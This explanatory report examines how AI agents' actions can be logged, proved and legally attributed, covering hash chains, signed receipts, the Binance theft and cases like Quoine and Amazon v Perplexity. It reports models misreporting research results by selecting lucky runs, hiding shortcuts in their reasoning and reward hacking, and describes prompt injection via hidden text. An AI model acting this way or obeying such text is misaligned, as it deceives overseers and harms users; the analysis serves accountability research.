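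Alice might not find every receipt either. If the log contains twenty that match her token but its operator returns only ten, all ten will verify and she won't know about the rest. She can avoid this by downloading the whole log, which requires transferring a lot of data, or by asking services to send each receipt to several logs.

Figuera's comparison makes Sello look more unusual than it is. He marks a rival project, Signet, as lacking signatures from the receiving service, but he also says it lets the receiving server sign its responses with its own key. Signet's use of signatures from both sides has an advantage over either signature alone. If Alice's agent signs the order and the shop signs the reply, the shop can't invent an order without the agent's key.

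### A formal definition of agent non-repudiation

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* defines agent non-repudiation for a chosen set of actions. A rule, $D$, selects the actions that the record must cover, such as purchases and messages. For every action $x_k$ that the agent carries out and for which $D(x_k)=1$, the record $L$ must contain an entry $e_k$ that binds together

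- $\alpha_k$, the identity of the agent
- $(\iota_k,\omega_k)$, the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the position of $x_k$ in the order of the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or changes any of these after the session, a verifier, $V$, must reject the record and find the altered entry. The definition also allows for several agents working at once. Each entry names the agent or sub-agent that acted, which avoids the confusion that shared keys cause in the Chinese system.

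One way to satisfy the definition is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it. A server run by someone other than the operator signs an opening record that fixes $D$, and the hash of this record is the first link, $\ell_0$. Each later link is

$$\ell_j=\mathrm{Hash}(e_j\parallel\ell_{j-1})$$

where $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. At the end of the session, the server signs the last link.

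A toy version can use the letter values from the shop example (A is 1, B is 2 and so on). Each link is the remainder after doubling the previous link, adding the new entry's letter values and digits, and dividing by 33. Suppose $\ell_0$ is 5, and Alice's agent finds a shirt, asks her whether to buy it, gets the answer no and buys it anyway.

| Entry | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---:|
| FIND SHIRT | 2 × 5 + 107 = 117 | 18 |
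| ASK ALICE NO | 2 × 18 + 90 = 126 | 27 |
| BUY 1 SHIRT | 2 × 27 + 123 = 177 | 12 |

The server signs 12. The operator later changes NO to YES in the entry about asking Alice, which raises the entry's letter total from 90 to 110. The verifier calculates 2 × 18 + 110 = 146, which leaves a remainder of 14. The stored link is 27, so the verifier rejects the record and reports that entry.

A more careful operator would also replace 27 with 14 and recalculate the last link, which becomes 19. The entries now fit together, but the server signed 12, so the record still fails. The mismatch shows that someone changed the record, but the verifier can't locate the change without a copy of the original links. Someone other than the operator therefore has to keep the intermediate links too, to meet the requirement to find the altered entry.

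All this protects an entry only after the system has written it. If faulty software had originally recorded YES, the chain would have preserved the mistake. The operator must also have no access to the server's key, because otherwise it could sign 19.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses "non-repudiability" in a narrower sense. Its theorem of that name concerns a signed block that links an event to a registered person's decision. According to the theorem, no attacker with realistic computing power can produce a different decision on the same event that verifies under that person's public key. This stops outsiders from altering a decision, but anyone with the private key could still sign two conflicting ones.

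### Actions that never reached the log

If the agent orders a second shirt without recording it, the chain still runs 5, 18, 27, 12, the server's signature is valid, and the verifier finds no fault. Checking the existing entries more carefully can't reveal the missing one.

The definition therefore comes with a separate completeness requirement, under which no designated action may take effect before the system has recorded it. One safeguard is a recording hook between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to place an order, the hook writes the entry before letting the order through. Merely instructing the agent to keep a log doesn't meet the requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry.

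The hook has to control every route to the action. If it covers the agent's purchasing tool but not its web browser, the agent can order through the browser without leaving an entry. The rule $D$ can also be too narrow, for example if it covers purchases but not deleted files.

A log entry written before the order goes out can't include the shop's reply, so the system needs a second entry for the result. If the connection fails between the two entries, the log may contain an order that the shop never received. This is the better kind of error, because an investigator can see that the result is missing and ask the shop.

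Receipts from the shop provide an independent check on the agent's own log. If Alice finds a receipt for a second shirt that isn't in the log, she knows something bypassed the hook. Figuera proposes comparing the two but has not built a tool to do it.

### Proving that an action meets a rule

A log is useful only after an agent has acted. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that, before an action happens, the agent attach to its request a proof that the action meets a stated rule. The system that receives the request rejects it if the proof fails.

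The method turns the rule into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes $(x-y)^2$, which is zero only when they are equal. "A and B" becomes a sum, because two numbers that can't be negative add up to zero only if both are zero. "A or B" becomes a product, which is zero if either is zero. A limit such as "less than $30" becomes zero if the price meets it and one if not.

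Suppose Alice allows exactly one shirt for less than $30. If $q$ is the quantity and $r$ is the result of the price check, her rule is

$$(q-1)^2+r=0$$

One shirt at $28 gives 0 + 0, so the order passes. Three shirts at $28 each give 4 + 0, and one shirt at $35 gives 0 + 1, so both orders fail.

The agent then produces a short cryptographic proof that the formula equals zero. The certificate contains this proof, an identifier for the rule, the proposed action and the public data needed to check it. It also identifies the approved verification key and settings, so the agent can't substitute easier ones.

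A shop could check a quantity and a price without a certificate. Certificates would be more useful when the calculation is long, since the shop wouldn't have to repeat it, or when some of the data is private. For example, Alice's agent could prove that a price is within her limit without revealing the limit. The rule would then have to link the hidden limit to something Alice had signed, or the agent could make up a higher one.

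Gabbay says that a certificate doesn't show that the rule was sensible, that the software translating it into arithmetic had no bugs, or that the settings were chosen properly. His paper works through the mathematics with small examples but includes no measurements of how long the proofs take.

### What works and what is still a draft

Signed receipts, by contrast, take little computing time. On an ordinary Apple laptop, Figuera's software typically took 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt was 467 bytes. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second would use 0.45 seconds of processor time every second to create receipts, a noticeable but manageable load. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they left out network delays.

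Persuading services to issue receipts is harder. Figuera says adoption of Sello in 2026 is zero because shops would bear the cost and currently have no reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts or payment companies could refuse to settle purchases without them.

Protected records of any kind were still rare in the spring of 2026. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks records on a scale from no protection, through append-only logs and hash chains, to digital signatures. Of the approaches it surveyed, only two offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

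K-Veritas, the software built to demonstrate the formal definition, is available and can record agent sessions. By October 2026 its public registry held 43 records, all about computing experiments rather than purchases or other dealings with third parties. Its developers acknowledge that someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed the software false data.

China has the clearest signs of deployment. On 26 June 2026 its market regulator released seven standards for connecting agents, which cover identity codes and identity management, according to Cao (2026) in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The standards are guidance, not binding rules. Within a month, organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, Wang and Xia (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*. In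 October a government research academy, CAICT, began a trial of its own identity network and invited outside developers to apply, according to the newspaper Securities Times in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. These reports don't show how often agents use their codes or whether anyone has relied on one in a dispute.

The system that divides Alice's identity between two agencies is a separate project. In July 2026 it was in internal testing, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter. Registration is voluntary under current law. Its developers have promised to report misuse and the number of traces, whether or not the results are favourable, as far as government secrecy rules allow.

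Most of the international work is at the draft stage. Several of the proposals for gateway receipts and chip-backed records are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and these don't have the IETF's endorsement. An IETF working group called SCITT is standardising signed receipts for public logs, but at the end of May none of its own drafts dealt with the actions of AI agents.

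In April, *AI Identity* found no widely used token format with a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically, and described AIMS, an IETF draft on the subject, as early-stage. According to the paper, a project on identity for software and AI agents at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence identifies the lack of a standard format for these chains as an obstacle to business adoption. If Alice's shopping agent uses a checkout agent to place an order, the shop therefore has no common way to check that her permission was passed on to the checkout agent.

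## What a signed agent record leaves unproved, 2024–2026

Suppose engineers overcome these obstacles, so that Alice's shopping agent has its own key, she has signed a mandate, the shop has issued a receipt, and every signature verifies. Alice and the shop agree that her agent bought the shirt, but they can still disagree about whether she wanted this shirt, whether text on a web page diverted the agent, and whether she read the request she approved. If several agents shared the work, it may be unclear which one made the mistake. The agent's own account of the purchase may also be false.

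### Instructions that allow a bad choice

Alice's mandate allows one shirt for less than $30. Her agent pays $29 for a child's polyester shirt from a seller that doesn't accept returns, although another shop had a cotton one in her size for $18. The order passes the arithmetic check in Gabbay's scheme because it meets her limits on quantity and price. The records prove what she signed and what the agent bought, but her complaint is about the size, the fabric, the return policy and the cheaper shirt the agent passed over, none of which her mandate covered.

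She could add her size, the fabric and a right to return the shirt. But she would have to think of every condition in advance, and the more she writes, the less work the agent saves her. Some conditions, such as "suitable for a job interview", are also hard to turn into a rule that software can check.

Agents can lose track of clear instructions too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The failures included poor awareness of resources, poor judgment about what was good enough to publish, and "instruction drift", in which an agent strays from its instructions.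 A second model failed in the same ways. These results show that an agent can carry out every step competently and still not do what its principal asked, though they don't show how often shopping agents go wrong, because buying a shirt is a much simpler task.

A log of the search would help Alice if it showed that her agent had found the $18 shirt and passed it over. If the agent never found that shirt, the log would show only that the agent searched badly.

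### Hostile text and a valid key

Agents read text written by strangers, such as product pages and emails, and some of it may contain instructions. The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, gives an example of prompt injection, an attack that uses such instructions. An AI tool summarises a document from a business partner that includes a hidden sentence with an instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address, and the tool treats this as a legitimate order.

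If a thief steals Alice's key and signs with it, she can truthfully say that somebody else did it. But an agent that is misled while doing a job she gave it signs with its own valid key, so nobody has been impersonated, and the second link in the chain of proof, that the key holder used the key, is still proved. The dispute is then about whether the agent had the authority to sign what it did. Lee makes the same point about company systems, where confirming who has logged in doesn't show that the company permits what they are doing.

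Revoking the key also helps less when an agent has been misled. It can stop a thief, but a misled agent may follow the same hidden instruction again if Alice gives it a new key. The closest human parallel is the Norwegian customer who read out her codes to a man she thought worked for her bank. She could describe the call afterwards, but evidence of what misled an agent may disappear unless somebody kept the text it read.

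Signed receipts may not preserve that text. Figuera's receipts contain hashes of an action's input and output instead of the full contents, which keeps the receipts small. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a customer review on the shop's website, and the shop deletes the review after Alice complains. The hash in the receipt no longer matches the page, which shows that the page has changed, but nobody can recover the old wording from the hash. If Alice's agent saved a copy, she can use the hash to prove that the copy is genuine. A dishonest shop could prevent this by signing the hash of a clean page from the start.

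Developers can test how often planted text diverts their agents, but a low rate wouldn't settle a particular dispute. If an agent obeyed one planted instruction in 200, an attacker who reached 10,000 such agents would still divert about 50 of them. Nor would the rate show that a hijack was very unlikely in Alice's case, as the shop might argue. Her purchase isn't a randomly chosen one, because she is disputing an order she says she didn't want, and such orders are much more common when an attack has worked.

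### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, apparently without stealing a signing key. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. Heffernan (2026) reports in *Binance* that the analysis firm TRM Labs found Binance's wallets had produced valid signatures for the attackers on one blockchain after another.

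*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer and login details, but the attackers already knew what he worked on and with whom. In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him for a position at a company that didn't exist. He downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

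On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions for the company's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

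Accounts differ on how much the AI tool mattered. Caixin's *币安：一场假面试引发的63亿美元加密货币劫案* (2026) says the attackers used it to obtain permission to sign. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, gives it a smaller role in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He says the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He says the rest of the attack used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and that "none of it required a model".

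Others blame AI more broadly. Shortly before Binance published its report, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quoted the company's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI was making hacking "so much easier". He meant attackers' use of AI, not Binance's own tool. The June infection happened when an engineer clicked a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. It didn't come from AI-written code, although Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who let AI write their code.

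Segal's account fits the timeline best. The AI tool helped the attackers move from one engineer's computer to two others, but the theft itself relied on stolen credentials. Without the tool, though, the attackers might have been slower or more visible.

The case also falls somewhere between a stolen key and a misled agent. If the attackers typed requests into the tool from the engineer's account, they were impersonating him, much as a thief does with a stolen BankID. If they gave the tool text that it treated as an instruction from someone else, they misled it. A signed log that showed only the tool, the account and the action could look the same in both cases. The signing service is easier to classify, because it signed as usual, with its own valid keys, for people who had no right to ask.

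Valid signatures didn't identify the thieves either. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, so they may get their money back even if nobody is held responsible for the theft.

Revocation and reporting deadlines work only if the person who notices the problem is willing to mention it. Segal explains that companies may learn of such attacks late because an engineer who becomes suspicious of a coding test has to admit to his employer that he was applying for other jobs. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

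### Approvals that nobody reads

One safeguard is to have a person approve each important step. A signed approval shows that the person's credential was used to approve the request, but not that the person read it.

Human approval of every step is impractical for some systems. Donnelly notes that exchanges keep some wallets online so they can pay withdrawals without waiting for a person. One wallet at the centre of the Binance theft had sent 18.9 million transactions. At ten seconds each, approving them would take a person 52,500 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work.

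Alice would face a smaller version of this problem. If her agent asks for permission 60 times an hour and she needs 20 seconds to read each request, she spends 20 minutes an hour reading. She may well start to approve requests out of habit. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this, because a person who approves 98 requests out of 100 may have read them all carefully and found only two problems. A better test would be to insert requests that clearly exceed the task and count how many of them people approve.

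In an individual dispute, the timing of an approval can be useful evidence. If the log shows that Alice approved a two-page order in less than a second, she almost certainly didn't read it. In the Aerotek case, time stamps helped the employer show that its workers had completed the forms. Similar time stamps could help Alice show that she approved the order without reading it, although people are generally bound by what they sign even if they haven't read it.

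Asking less often might make each answer more meaningful. Patco's bank did the opposite when it began asking security questions for almost every payment. Lee recommends recording who approved the important actions, so a company would have to decide which actions are important enough to need a person's approval.

### Several agents and one budget

Suppose Alice gives her shopping agent $30 to spend, and it delegates to two checkout agents, allowing each to spend up to $20. OpenID Connect for Agents says a handoff must not widen the permission it came from, and both handoffs would satisfy that rule. But together the checkout agents can spend $40. To enforce Alice's limit, somebody has to keep a running total and check it before each purchase.

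An instruction can also change as agents pass it on. Suppose Alice asks her agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent passes this on as "shirt, under $30", and the next agent buys one. Each agent may have stayed within the permission it received. To find out where the words "not to buy it" disappeared, an investigator needs the messages each agent received and sent, which a signature on the final order doesn't contain.

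Figuera's receipts identify an agent by a value from its access token, so two checkout agents with the same token would have the same identifier. The receipts would show that one of Alice's agents placed the order, but not which one.

Binance's attackers also moved from one engineer's computer to the AI tool, then to two developers' systems and finally to the signing service. The resulting signatures did not record the fake job interview in September.

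### Authentic records with misleading contents

A signed report may have been misleading from the start. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI found misleading reporting in the work of two leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new technique for improving an AI model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that the models had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

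Both models' write-ups overstated their results. The models repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose the ordinary method scores 51 and a useless new method scores 48, 50, 51 and 55 in four runs. The new method's average is also 51, but reporting only the best run would show a gain of 4 points. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

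If someone had signed these write-ups, every signature would have been valid. The transcripts of the models' work were more informative, because they showed that both models had recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

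The researchers also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably encountered the human technique, SDPO, during training. Astra based its method on a partial copy of SDPO without mentioning it, but it had searched the project's code for "SDPO". The search record is stronger evidence than Astra's description of its method because it shows what Astra did.

### What an agent's written reasoning proves

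Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. The value of a signed copy as evidence depends partly on how the developer trained the model, so the copy may not make up for what McCullagh and Caelli found missing from digital signatures, a witness to what happened at the time.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly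 the same rate, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 1,260 at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would wrongly think that shortcuts had become rarer.

A model's reasoning can also describe honest work that it didn't do. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models. When training penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

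An investigator should therefore give more weight to an admission than to an innocent explanation. Fable's remark about fishing for better results is hard to explain away, especially since the log also contains the repeated runs. If Alice's agent wrote "the user wants this shirt today" before buying it, that might be why it bought the shirt, or it might have had little to do with the purchase. If the agent didn't mention the instruction hidden in a review, that is weak evidence that it ignored the instruction. Anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning should also have to show whether training penalised what the model wrote, which usually only the developer knows.

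### How detailed logs and narrow mandates help

Supporters of agent records can reasonably reply that human signers leave far less evidence. When Alice clicks "I agree", nobody records which paragraphs she read, what she believed or which alternatives she considered. An agent's log can include the pages it opened, the options it rejected and every message it sent. Epoch's researchers found the repeated runs and the search for SDPO because they had the transcripts. A human researcher doing the same things might not have written any of it down.

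Narrow mandates can also prevent some disputes. Lee recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. He would limit which data an AI tool can reach and where it can send data, instead of only telling it to ignore outside instructions. An agent that can search for shirts but can't pay for them won't buy one, even if a review it reads contains instructions to do so.

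| Dispute | How a detailed log helps | How a narrow mandate helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose badly | It shows which options the agent found | It excludes the bad choices that Alice foresaw |
| Hostile text diverted the agent | It preserves the text, if the system stores what the agent read | It limits the damage when an attack works |
| Alice approved without reading | It shows how long she took | It leaves fewer steps for her to approve |
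| Several agents were involved | It shows where the instruction changed, if each agent records what it received and sent | It limits each agent, but the total only if somebody keeps count |
| The agent's account is misleading | It lets an investigator compare the account with the agent's actions | It hardly helps |

Lee warns that detailed logs can accumulate personal data and trade secrets, and advises companies to limit what they store, how long they keep it and who can see it. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days will protect its customers' privacy, but it may have no record left when a customer disputes an older purchase.

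Someone also has to examine the log. Epoch's researchers had to check each of the models' results, which is worthwhile for a published study but not for a $29 shirt. Figuera describes two proposals that could automate some of this work. In one, by Abhivansh Gupta, a second agent compares the first agent's plans with what it does. In the other, by Abhinaba Basu, the software that runs the agent signs a receipt each time the agent uses a tool, which could expose a false claim to have run a search. But the operator controls that software, so Basu's receipts don't protect Alice from a dishonest operator.

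The operator may also hold the only complete log. Alice would then have to ask the company she blames for the evidence, much as the sub-postmasters had to get Fujitsu's list of known errors from the Post Office.

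## The law decides whose act an automated action is, 1999–2026

Even with a complete log, a court needs a rule for deciding whether the agent's purchase counts as Alice's act. American lawmakers wrote such rules long before AI agents could shop, because companies were already trading by computer. A warehouse's program might reorder printer paper whenever stock fell below 20 boxes, and the supplier's program might accept the order without anyone at either company reviewing it.

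The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 calls a program that acts automatically an electronic agent. The law firm Proskauer explains that under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A contract requires intention, and the drafters wrote in their comment that this intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". In their view, the program's actions bind whoever uses it. The definition of an electronic agent is arguably broad enough to include AI agents.

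The comment seems to assume that the programming and the use express the same intention. That was plausible for a warehouse that commissioned its own software, but a consumer's AI agent comes from a developer with its own interests. Proskauer imagines a developer that programs its agent to buy from a preferred shop whose goods aren't the best value. The comment doesn't explain whose intention counts in that case.

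Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose a woman types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can cancel it if she promptly tells the shop about the mistake, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. She normally wouldn't have this right if the site had shown her a confirmation page.

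The part of section 10 that covers errors an individual makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent probably won't help users whose own AI agents misunderstand them, though Proskauer suggests that section 10 may. If the woman's own agent orders 100, she hasn't made a mistake in dealing with the shop's software. She has a better chance under another part of section 10. If the two sides had agreed that she would confirm every order and the shop skipped that step, she might be able to avoid an error that the confirmation would have caught. Otherwise she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

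### "Legally attributable to the person to be bound"

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't say what makes an action attributable. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the condition as leaving courts room to decide.

In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Under E-SIGN, the user can't reject the order just because software placed it. But the Act doesn't settle whether an order for 202 boxes is attributable to someone who wanted two, or who must prove it. A court would have to look to state law, the shop's terms or the agent provider's terms, which often place the risk on the user.

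Some state laws are more explicit. Under section 9 of the Uniform Act, a signature is attributable to a person if it "was the act of the person". The Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* adds "or the person's electronic agent". A shop in Arizona therefore doesn't have to argue that the software's order was the customer's own act, but it must still show that the software was hers, and she might reply that it belonged to the company that ran it.

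A Maryland provision, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, also mentions electronic agents. It goes further by including anyone bound "under agency or other law", and puts the burden of proof on the relying party. But it belongs to a statute on computer information, such as software licences, so it wouldn't cover the dog food. Neither state's text specifies what happens when an agent that clearly belongs to the customer misunderstands her.

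### The United Nations rule on unexpected actions

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, sets rules for deciding whose act an automated action is (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The accompanying guide for legislators suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An action can be attributed to the user even if they didn't know about each step, and they can't avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

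Article 7 identifies the person behind a system's output and rules out the system itself as the responsible party. According to the guide, it doesn't verify who sent a message or decide who is liable. This attribution is narrower than that in Article 13 of the 1996 Model Law, which helps decide whether a message came from its apparent sender or an impostor.

Article 8 allows a party to escape some unexpected actions. The other side can't rely on an action if

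- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other side knew, or should have known, that this party didn't expect it.

Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders 10 boxes of cups from the same supplier every month and one day orders 10,000. The café couldn't reasonably have expected this, and the supplier knows the order history and should realise that something is wrong, so the supplier can't hold the café to the order. If the agent orders 14 boxes instead, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake and the order probably stands.

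The guide says Article 8 also covers interference by third parties. The article could therefore apply when hidden text on a web page diverts a buyer's agent, but only if the seller knew or should have known that the buyer didn't expect the purchase. A seller who planted the text would know this, but an honest seller whose page contained a stranger's malicious review might not, and could then hold the buyer to the purchase.

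Article 8 is optional because some drafters thought existing contract law could handle unexpected actions. It also creates no presumption and doesn't allocate the burden of proof. The Model Law doesn't cover the café's claim against the company that supplied its agent.

It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. An overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this Model Law.

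### What the programmer knew

The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what a party knows or intends when software acts for it, but left the question to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal had faced it in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's platform with software that set its own prices. When the software lacked enough market data, it offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether for 10 bitcoin per unit.

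In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems properly, which caused most of the other offers to disappear from its platform. Its software then wrongly flagged some customers as no longer having enough collateral for their loans and bought ether on their behalf at the only price available. B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin each. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

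Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers would never have knowingly paid 250 times the market price. Under Singapore law, this argument required B2C2 to have known about the customers' mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened. The majority held that the court should consider what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known that only someone mistaken would accept the price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. He hadn't, so Quoine lost on the contract claim.

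Lord Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that there was a serious error. Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to his view, because it takes account of what the other party should have known.

The majority's test suits a program that always does the same thing given the same data, because its programmer chose the price in advance. Nobody at an AI company decides in advance that an agent will buy 101 packs of dog food. The developer trains the model, another company may add tools, and the user writes a short request, so a court would have to choose whose knowledge to examine. The trial judge had expressed no view on AI that might be said to have a mind of its own.

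If courts looked only for a person who foresaw the exact transaction, they would rarely find one, and a company could benefit from obvious errors as long as its staff didn't look. Lord Mance's approach avoids both problems and is the better one for AI agents.

### A chatbot's promise and an autonomous agent's harm

Companies have also tried to blame the software itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a promise by the airline's website chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, said the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

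The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

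Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had changed his contract. The tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, but a company would struggle to find a principled reason to answer for its web pages and not its chatbot.

A California statute, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

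If an AI agent deletes a firm's customer files, the agent's developer can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it. The developer can argue that a faulty disk destroyed the files, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the firm had switched off its backups. The firm must still prove its claim, for example by showing that the developer was careless.

A developer might still use some of the banned argument in a foreseeability defence, by saying that it couldn't have predicted what such an independent system would do. A court could respond by asking whether the general danger was foreseeable, instead of the exact action. A developer that gives an agent permission to delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, even if it can't predict which.

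### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Courts may also attribute the same automated action to different people, depending on the law they are applying. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It alleged that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms.

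On 9 March 2026, a federal district court provisionally barred an AI assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Power Ventures*, an earlier case under which a website can block a third party even if the user consents.

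The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the assistant worked on the evidence before the court:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's page.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
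3. The servers tell the assistant what to do next, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries this out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, partly because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

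The ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission is enough. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court never decided whether the access was authorised, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed anything. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might have claims against them.

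The decision also depends heavily on where the software runs. The result might be different for an agent whose servers connect directly to Amazon, even though a customer who types "buy dog food" may not know or care whether the browser is on her laptop or in the provider's data centre. This may be a sensible way to interpret a law against breaking into computers, but it would be a poor way to decide who has to pay for the order.

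Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

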